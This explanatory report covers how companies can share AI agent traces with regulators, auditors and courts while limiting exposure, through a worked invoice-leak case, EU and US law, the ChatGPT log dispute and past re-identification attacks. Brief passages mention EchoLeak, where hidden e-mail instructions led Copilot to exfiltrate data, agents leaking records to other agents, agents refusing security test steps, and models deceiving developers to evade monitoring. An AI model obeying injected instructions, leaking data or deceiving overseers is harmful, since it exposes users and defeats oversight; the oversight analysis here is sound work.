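# Sharing AI agent logs with regulators and auditors without exposing sensitive data

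## What an agent log contains and who asks to see it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code runner. While it works, the software around it records what the user asked, what the model wrote before each step, which tools it used and what they returned. The record of one run is called a trace, and a company's log is all the traces and system records it keeps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" just as broadly, for any record that comes from using an AI system. The guide has contributors from the British and American government bodies for AI testing.

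People outside the company want these records because an agent's final answer can look fine even when something went wrong during the run. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare workflow that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. In the paper's tests of multi-agent systems, which used models from 2024, final outputs leaked data unnecessary for the task 27.2% of the time, and messages between agents did so 68.8% of the time. To catch these leaks, an auditor has to read the internal messages, including any medical records in them.

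The log holder is the company that keeps the log. It may be the developer, which built the AI system, or a deployer, which uses the system in its own work or service. An overseer is a regulator, auditor, evaluator or investigator from outside that company.

In an invented example, a company's customer-service agent ran 50,000 tasks in a month, one per customer. In 60 of them, about one in 830, it sent one customer's records to another. The company has since changed the agent, and a regulator asks how often the error happened, why, and whether the fix works.

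### One trace, field by field

One of the 60 runs began when a customer, Ana Lima, asked the company to e-mail her last three invoices to her. She wrote that she and her husband had separated in March and that her lawyer needed the invoices. The agent searched for her account number, but the database timed out. It searched again by surname and postcode alone, found three invoices for a neighbour, Andre Lima, and e-mailed them to Ana.

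Her request for her own invoices is the standard for judging everything after it. The request also includes her name, her e-mail address and news of a separation that the company did not need to know about.

The system instructions, which the company gives the agent at the start of every run, come before the request. They can prove whether anyone told the agent to match an account number before sending documents. If nobody did, all 50,000 runs had the same flaw, and it happened to cause errors in 60 of them. The instructions may also state how large a refund the agent can grant and which signs of fraud it checks for, which would be useful to competitors and fraudsters.

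The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. In this trace, the model might have written that the account search had failed and that surname and postcode would be enough. No other field explains the choice so directly. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into flaws in the system's design, conditions in its surroundings and errors in how the agent handles the task. They say a user's prompt helps identify only causes in the surroundings, while reasoning text helps identify all three kinds. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so an overseer should check it against what the agent did.

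Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Without the reasoning, analysts can only infer why an agent acted from what it did. Keeping the reasoning creates a privacy problem, however, because it often contains users' sensitive data even when the final answer does not, according to earlier work cited by El Yagoubi and colleagues.

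A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values that the agent passes to it. Ana's account number appears in the arguments of the first search but not the second, which is the best evidence of cause in the trace. The 23 experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) about reporting attacks against agents would also record the identity behind each call, meaning whether the agent acted with the user's permissions or its own. This matters here because an agent that could open only Ana's account could not have fetched Andre's invoices. They would also keep track of authentication tokens, the strings that work as an agent's password. Anyone who reads the log could use a token that is still valid to open the database.

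The tool result proves the error, since the invoices in it bear Andre's name and account number. It is also probably the worst field to hand over. The database returned whole documents, so the trace of someone else's question now contains Andre's address, bank details and payment history.

The log records a timeout error next to the first search, which shows why the agent ran a second one. The word "timeout" reveals little, but a full error message can include the server's address, file paths and occasionally a password.

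The final action, the e-mail to Ana, turned an internal mix-up into a disclosure. The log entry proves that the agent gave the command to send the message, but the mail server's records are needed to show that it arrived. The entry also links Ana's address to Andre's documents in a single line.

The trace also contains timestamps and counts, which record when each step began, how many rows came back, and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model used. A regulator could use these to see whether the 60 errors occurred in hours when the database was slow. They contain no names, but an exact time or an unusual number of rows may match something an outsider already knows.

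### What logging guidance tells companies to record

Not every company will have all of these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, publishes conventions for generative AI, which still have "Development" status. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the chat history, the system instructions, and tool arguments and results, and warn that each may contain sensitive information. Software that follows the conventions should record none of them unless the operator opts in.

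By default, Ana's trace would show that the agent called a search tool twice, that the first call timed out, and that it then called an e-mail tool, along with the model's name and some token counts. The regulator could not learn from it whose invoices went where. A log can also show that a model reasoned at length without including the reasoning text, because the message format in OpenTelemetry's Python library has a slot for that text, while OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* list of fields has a separate count of reasoning tokens.

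For live services that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. A company that does this before a regulator asks for logs can open the content of chosen runs and leave the rest closed.

Incident specialists want far more logged than the default. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for everything in the model's context, all its reasoning tokens, and every change to the agent's memory, in tamper-resistant form. They note that the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, with at least six months' retention, but does not prescribe fields for tool calls or memory. They concede that logging this much conflicts with data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than a purpose needs. They propose separating the evidence a company logs from the information it discloses.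 That seems right for the invoice case, because if the company never recorded whose invoices the search returned, careful sharing later cannot recover that information.

### Four kinds of sensitive content

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that there is no settled classification of sensitive data in agent systems. The paper sorts the ways an agent can mishandle data, including disclosure to the wrong recipient, which was the fault in the invoice case. A company deciding what to share will find it more useful to ask whom the content would harm if it got out.

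Some of the information in the log would harm users if disclosed, such as Ana's address, her separation, and whatever else she typed. Some would harm people who appear in the trace but took no part in the run, including Ana's husband, her lawyer, and Andre, who is a customer. None of them chose to tell the agent anything, and they probably do not know that the record exists. Third parties are involved wherever agents act on shared systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

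Credentials and security details in a log endanger the systems themselves, and they get there through routine programming. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, and found leaks in 520. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. If a programmer prints a password while checking that the code works, the agent's software feeds the printed output back to the model, and the password ends up in the trace.

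The remaining kind of sensitive data is trade secrets, which include the system instructions, the design of the tools, and the methods that a model's reasoning may reveal. Leaking them causes commercial harm, which the company has its own reasons to overstate. The remedies also differ by kind, since a company can replace a leaked password within minutes but cannot undo the disclosure of Ana's separation.

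### Identifiers, pseudonyms and re-identification

A direct identifier, such as Ana's e-mail address or account number, names a person or account by itself. An indirect identifier singles someone out only when combined with other details or outside knowledge. Thousands of people live in Ana's town and many couples separate in any month, but a woman who separated in March and hired a lawyer may well be the only one in her postcode. Re-identification means working out who a record is about after someone has removed the names.

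Tool calls alone can reveal personal details about a user. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, had agents carry out tasks for them in travel, health, shopping and career learning, and then showed other AI models the tool calls but not the conversations. The models guessed 26.25% of the attributes correctly, compared with 17.97% when they saw no calls. Linking one user's tasks across all four areas raised the figure to 32.77%. These gains are modest, and the models recovered highly specific identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts. The calls revealed something about what kind of person the user was but almost never gave a name, so the danger is that a reader could combine them with other information.

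A pseudonym is a token that consistently replaces an identifier within a stated scope. If "C-17" replaces Ana throughout her trace and "C-42" replaces Andre, a regulator can still see that the person who asked and the owner of the invoices are different people. If the scope is the whole month, so that "C-42" always replaces Andre, a reader could also connect Ana's trace to the one from his own request and learn more about him from both traces than from either alone.

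### Why a trace is harder to clean than a table

Wang and colleagues describe agent logs as semi-structured, with free-form content inside a fixed structure of identifiers, timings and links between steps. Deleting the name column from a customer table removes the names, but Ana's separation appears in an ordinary sentence, with no column heading to mark it as sensitive.

Repeated copies make sensitive data harder to remove from a log. Andre's name is in the invoices, and may appear again in the agent's reasoning, the attachment filenames and the email text. In OpenTelemetry's format, the model input field holds the chat history that the model received, so each further call to the model can record the earlier steps again. Anyone removing the name has to find every copy, because a single missed one still exposes it.

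Some of the copies do not look like names because software routinely rewrites text to pass it between systems. In a web address, ana.lima@example.com becomes ana.lima%40example.com. In base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters, it becomes YW5hLmxpbWFAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=, which anyone can easily decode. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built synthetic traces around a wrong-customer error much like this one and found that conventional redaction left an encoded e-mail address in a notification. They also found that row counts alone can identify customers to someone who knows how many records each customer has.

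### Who asks, and what they want to know

A regulator enforces rules on behalf of the public and can usually compel a company to answer its questions. It wants to know how many people an error affected, whether the company broke a rule and whether the problem has stopped. An auditor under contract is paid, often by the company itself, to check conduct against a standard or a promise. Shi and DiFranzo expect auditors to need the origin of each record, the permissions in force and the version of the policy that applied at the time.

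Evaluators study how an AI system behaves, and some now work inside the company that runs it, with access closer to an employee's than a visitor's. They ask what the agent can do, what it tends to do, and whether a test measured what it was meant to. Dubois and colleagues give an example that shows why evaluators want the raw text. An agent scored unexpectedly low on a set of security tasks, and the logs showed that it had declined some key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. A company that paraphrased its logs before sharing them could accidentally erase such a pattern.

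Incident investigators start from a harm and work backwards. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. The public notices described what happened but did not explain how or why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning, the outputs and a record of what Microsoft changed afterwards to establish this.

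Customers such as Andre also have a claim to information from the log, though a narrower one. According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected third party may need to know only what action involved them, under what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible and how to seek correction.

The regulator in the invoice case needs different information for each of its questions. To learn how often the error happened, it needs to know only whether the owner of the records matched the customer who asked, but it needs this for all 50,000 traces. The company itself counted the 60 errors, and a regulator who receives only those 60 traces cannot check whether there were more. To learn why the error happened, it needs the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and errors from the failed runs, and from some runs in which the database also timed out but the customer still got the right invoices. To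 learn whether the fix works, it needs traces from runs after the change, so the month's log is not enough.

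## Defining the request and its legal limits

If the regulator in the invoice case asks for "the logs", it is asking for 50,000 traces, most of them irrelevant to its questions. It would do better to ask for the least evidence that could answer each question. Sometimes a count of errors is enough, and that identifies nobody. Other questions may need a random sample of runs or a few fields from every run. Some need full traces with the chain of thought, which expose the most private information. Ana's trace, for example, mentions her separation and includes Andre's bank details.

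### Matching the three questions to evidence

| The regulator's question | Least evidence that settles it | What can stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the error happen? | From all 50,000 runs, a pseudonym for the customer who asked and one for each person whose records the agent sent | Messages, reasoning and documents |
| Why did it happen? | One copy of the system instructions, plus tool calls, errors and reasoning from the 60 failed runs and from 60 runs that also hit a timeout but ended well | The contents of the invoices, and nearly all other runs |
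| Does the fix work? | A record of what the company changed, the same pseudonyms from runs after the change, and tests on invented customers | Almost everything that real customers wrote |

The regulator needs to define what to count before the company collects any data. An "error" could include every run in which the agent opened another customer's records, or only those in which it sent them. One surname search could return invoices for three neighbours, so 60 failed runs may have exposed more than 60 people. Some mismatches between the requester and the customer are innocent, such as when a customer's lawyer asks for documents with permission. If the regulator leaves these choices open, the company will make them, probably in its own favour.

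Reading a random sample of full traces is a poor alternative when errors are rare. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain 1.2 of the 60 known errors on average, and about 30% of the time it would contain none. The regulator also wants to know how many errors the company missed among the 49,940 runs it called clean. If the regulator reads 3,000 of those and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the company missed no more than about 50. Lowering that limit to five would require reading about 20,000 traces, including everything those customers typed. The regulator can answer the question better, with far less exposure, by using pseudonyms from all 50,000 runs. Since the company's own software produces the pseudonyms, the regulator should still compare a few dozen with the full traces.

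To find the cause, the regulator should start with the tool calls. If all 60 failed runs contain a timeout followed by a search without an account number, it can tell what went wrong mechanically without reading the model's reasoning. It needs the reasoning to learn why the model treated a surname and postcode as enough, and ten traces may be sufficient if they agree. It needs the comparison runs to check whether the fault was limited to the failed runs. The agent may have fallen back on the surname search after every timeout and found the right account whenever no neighbour shared the surname, in which case the fault was present in far more than 60 runs.

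If the fix had done nothing, 2,500 new runs would have only about a 5% chance of showing no errors. That many runs without an error is therefore decent evidence of improvement, provided that the database still times out as often as before. If timeouts were rarer during those runs, a useless fix would look like a success. The company can avoid this problem by forcing timeouts in a test system filled with invented customers and handing over the complete traces.

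### What the EU AI Act lets authorities see

Whether the regulator can require any of this depends on the law it acts under. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing (listed in Annex III) and safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail for people to spot risks and monitor how the systems run. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

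Article 21 of the EU AI Act entitles a national authority to see a developer's logs if it makes a reasoned request. Deployers have only a general duty to cooperate with authorities, which could matter where the deployer holds the traces and the developer has none. Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, allows the authority to request only data "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising its powers. The authority must also protect trade secrets, secure the data, and delete them once it no longer needs them.

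The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 normally gives them 15 days from learning of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can file an incomplete report and finish it later. While investigating, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The company in the invoice case changed its agent before the regulator asked anything, so it might have broken this rule if its agent had been high-risk.

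The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The article on incident reports is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

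The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which most agents run on. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, reported in May 2026 that the political deal had not changed the date the Office's enforcement starts, 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from these developers, but it must state the purpose of each request and specify what it covers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly, with outside experts if it wishes. Neither article mentions agent traces, though "information" is probably broad enough to include them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*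 (2026).

An agent that e-mails invoices is probably not high-risk. In the EU, the regulator asking about it would more likely be a data protection authority acting under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 58 of the GDPR empowers the authority to obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work.

### Incident reports in California and New York

The two main American state laws on advanced AI require incident reports but not traces. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form covers the date,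 the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same, but has a shorter deadline. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, starting when they determine or reasonably believe that it has occurred. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

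Both laws define an incident narrowly. Ana and Andre's case would not qualify, since nobody died and no catastrophe followed. However, one listed kind of incident would be hard to establish without traces. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer could report such an event in a short, plain statement, but an outsider would need to see the model's reasoning alongside its actions to verify it.

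Developers may redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports that both laws make them publish. They may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A developer that redacts must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law extends this permission to the incident reports that go to the state, which makes sense because both laws keep those reports out of public view.

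In California and New York, incident reports and assessments of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law. California also exempts whistleblowers' reports. But the exemptions cover "a report", and a trace that an official asks for later may not count as part of one, so a company should settle that in writing before sending the trace. Officials may also share reports with other government bodies. New York's exemption still applies when they do, but a state cannot exempt anything from the federal records law, and California's officials can send reports to the federal government. Before sharing a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York's officials may consider them but don't have to.

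### Privacy law, contracts and secrecy

Outside those exemptions, the ordinary law on personal data, contracts and secrets sets the limits. Data minimisation is a binding principle of the GDPR, and it covers both how long a company keeps a log and how much of it the company shares. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says companies should not keep data longer than they need it. Minimisation does not justify showing a regulator nothing. If the regulator's purpose requires matching fields from 50,000 runs, the minimum is 50,000 rows.

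The company also needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data, meaning one of the grounds listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. When an EU or national authority uses a legal power to demand records, the company can rely on its legal obligation to comply. It has no such obligation under a voluntary access agreement with an outside evaluator, so it will usually have to rely on legitimate interests. It must then show that the sharing serves a real interest, that less data would not be enough, and that the interests of the people in the log do not outweigh it. Consent is rarely practical. The company could ask Ana, but her trace also concerns her husband and Andre. If customers have mentioned their health, religion or sex life, the company needs a further justification under Article 9. A demand from an authority outside the EU is harder to meet lawfully, because under Article 48 a foreign order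 does not by itself justify a transfer.

Replacing names with pseudonyms eases these duties but does not end them. In EDPS v SRB (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because this depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. The company can link "C-17" back to Ana, so her trace remains personal data for the company even if an auditor cannot identify her.

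Contracts can forbid disclosures that privacy law would allow. A developer often holds traces on behalf of the deployers that pay for its model, and under Article 28 of the GDPR it may use personal data in them only on the deployer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. Business contracts commonly add a confidentiality clause that permits legally required disclosures but obliges the developer to warn the customer first. A company that wants to share logs voluntarily should therefore start by sorting them by contract. Consumer terms matter too. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that OpenAI let outside firms review millions of conversations without consent, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, but a log holder invites similar claims if its privacy notice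 doesn't mention reviewers.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the American Defend Trade Secrets Act both protect information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to an American agency, the Supreme Court reasoned that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A company can still show a regulator its system instructions, but it should first make sure the regulator has a duty to keep them confidential. It should also mark which parts are secret, rather than marking everything, which makes the claim less believable.

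Companies worry about freedom-of-information law because an agency may have to release their records to anyone who asks, including a competitor. The American federal statute exempts confidential commercial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A log holder should therefore ask for that assurance in writing. A separate exemption covers personal files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. The agency still makes the first decision about release, and the company may have to sue to stop it. Agent logs lack the blanket protection that census law gives to people's answers. Sensitive traces are safer from disclosure if the agency inspects them on the company's systems and takes away only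 its findings.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case in New York has applied many of these limits to real logs. The logs are records of chats, not agent traces, and the people asking for them are opponents in a lawsuit. Still, the main disagreement, which would be familiar to any regulator, is whether the log holder should hand over everything or only the records relevant to the question.

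The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for such chats. It later told the court that it compresses old conversations for storage, which leaves only details such as the creation date searchable (OpenAI, 2025). The two sides therefore began negotiating over a sample of chats.

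Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting logs, some at users' request. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). A lawsuit between two companies thus stopped OpenAI from erasing chats that users thought they had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep newly created logs ended that September.

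The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They picked the conversations themselves from a list of metadata. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education customers, as well as API customers, who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI then began decompressing the chats and running them through software that removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers.

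In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample, and OpenAI refused. It argued that a chat about someone's immigration status, finances or trading strategy can still be private after identifiers are removed, and that the users had no say in the case. OpenAI pointed out that the court had shielded the Times's own chat logs from disclosure. It also made its argument to users in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

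As a narrower alternative, the company offered to search the sample for set terms and for runs of words shared with the publishers' articles, and to produce the matches. For the rest, the two sides would rely on metadata and automatic labels describing how people use ChatGPT. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

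Chats selected by word matching would have been close to the least evidence needed to show whether ChatGPT reproduced the articles, although word matching can miss a loose paraphrase. But OpenAI also claimed fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and the ordinary chats mattered to that defence. Judge Wang ordered production of the whole sample in November and refused to reconsider on 3 December. She found that chats containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims, that chats showing other uses were relevant to OpenAI's defences, and that production would burden users only minimally. A log holder that wants to cite its thousands of uneventful runs will struggle to withhold them.

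Judge Wang had also cited a case in which another court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so no one in that case had weighed users' privacy, but this did not persuade her. When a company agrees to share logs on generous terms, courts may come to expect similar terms from others.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, writing that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against relevance, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. The rulings rejected OpenAI's plan to search the chats first and produce only the relevant ones, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Judge Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government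 had wiretapped, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found that OpenAI had cited "no caselaw requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible". An American litigant seeking logs therefore does not face the "strictly necessary" test that binds an authority under the EU's AI Act.

Because the whole sample was to be handed over, much of the users' protection came from limits on who could read it and where. *OpenAI vs New York Times*, a news article on the order, reports that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and hired technical consultants may read the chats. They must show identification, leave their devices outside, and read the chats in secure rooms with no internet connection. A protective order, a court's binding instruction to keep evidence confidential, covers the data.

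OpenAI delivered the de-identified sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, according to the motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed the following July. The motion gives only the publishers' side, but it quotes the hearing at which Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI had added extra layers to its usual AI redaction tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". It supplied a less redacted copy on 22 January 2026, a week before evidence collection ended. The publishers complain that even this copy hides some of their own names and web domains, the terms they most needed to search for. The two sides could have found the problem in an afternoon by trying the tool on a thousand chats and checking whether the publishers' searches still worked.

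The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 5% of the conversations they had chosen for the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10%, although those figures add up to about 9%. They believe the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web, which were the chats they cared about most.

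The dispute grew in March 2026, when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may show more copying than later ones. The publishers say an OpenAI witness admitted in April that the company had de-identified the 78 million logs by June 2023 and had tools to search them, after OpenAI had told the court for two years that it could not run such searches. OpenAI responded in May that the publishers had been able to inspect the dataset since April 2025.

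The publishers now want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs contain substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. In its 13 August reply, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order to produce the sample. The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. As of 2 November, the court had also not ruled on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

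## How records thought anonymous were traced to people

OpenAI argued that a chat can still contain private information after the names are removed. Past data releases support that view. Several organisations have published or shared records without names, and outsiders identified people in them by matching the remaining details to other information.

### Hospital visits, web searches and film ratings

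In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers hospital records covering about 135,000 people. It removed names, addresses and Social Security numbers but kept each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which included the same three details alongside each voter's name. The state's governor, William Weld, was on the list. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could then pick out his hospital records, including his diagnoses and prescriptions.

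Birth date, sex and ZIP code can together single someone out because there are so many possible combinations. With 365 birthdays, about 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 58,400 combinations within each ZIP code. If 10,000 people in a ZIP code were spread evenly over these, about 84% would be the only person with their combination. Sweeney estimated from census data that 87% of Americans were unique in this way, though the computer scientist Philippe Golle later put the figure at about 63%. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out that the voter list omitted many Cambridge residents, so it could not prove that Weld was the only match. News reports about his time in hospital helped to confirm that the record was his.

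In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of web searches by about 658,000 users, with a number in place of each name. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a local subdivision, according to *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006). Reporters from the New York Times traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. Because one number linked all her searches, tracing her through those about her town also exposed those about her health and her friends. AOL withdrew the file, but *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* notes that copies were still circulating. The digital-rights group EFF accused AOL of unfair and deceptive trade practices in its *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* to the Federal Trade Commission.

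The same year, Netflix published dated film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that someone who knows a little about a subscriber's viewing can find that subscriber's record. Their method gave more weight to rarely watched films and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best. An attacker who already knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could identify that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. The researchers also tried a few dozen people who had posted public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, and found two of them in the Netflix data. The matched records revealed the subscribers' apparent political preferences.

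### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

A table of counts can describe a single person if it covers a small enough area, even though it names nobody. In 2010, the US Census Bureau restricted individual records more than counts. It released only a 10% sample of the records, and located people only by areas of at least 100,000 residents. But it published tables of counts for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. It protected the tables mainly by swapping, which means exchanging some households with similar ones nearby before counting them.

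*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a study largely by Census Bureau staff, tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the census's published tables. The simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he was not Hispanic. Together they give a full record that no single table contains.

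For larger blocks, the researchers wrote the tables as equations. The census categories for sex (2), age group (38), race (63) and ethnicity (2) allow 9,576 kinds of person. If x₁ is the number of residents of the first kind, x₂ of the second, and so on, every published count is a sum of some of these numbers. For example, if a table shows three women aged 55 to 59, the numbers for all kinds of women in that age group add up to three. Each number must be zero or a positive whole number. Software then searches for values that satisfy all the equations.

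For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits the census tables. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives there can learn from the tables that his census record lists him as White and not Hispanic.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution, so an outsider could prove the reconstruction correct without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, with ages kept in groups, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could be wrong. Each extra table narrows the possibilities, so leaving out two of the 34 sets reduced the number of people in blocks with a single solution to 83 million.

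A correct reconstruction is a copy of the Bureau's swapped file, in which some households are in the wrong block. To test whether it exposed real people, the researchers used block, sex and age to match the rebuilt records to lists of names, then compared race and ethnicity with the actual census answers. Most people share the race of most of their neighbours, so a correct guess about them proves little. The researchers therefore looked at people who were the only one of their sex and age group in their block and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common one there. The blocks with a single solution contained 3.4 million such people, and the attack was right for 95% of them. Across all the tests, accuracy for such people ranged from 60.3% to 95.4%.

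### How much of the matching was chance

The details of an earlier version of the experiment had become public in 2021, when John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, described it in a court case. That version used fewer tables, and 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches would occur by chance.

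They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the blocks 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's rate.

The Bureau had also matched its rebuilt records to commercial lists and reported that it could re-identify 16.85% of the population. According to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), the total rose to about 180 million people, or 58%, if the attacker had accurate names and addresses. Ruggles and Van Riper replied that only 45% of the rebuilt records matched anyone in the commercial lists on block, age and sex, a lower match rate than their randomly generated people had achieved.

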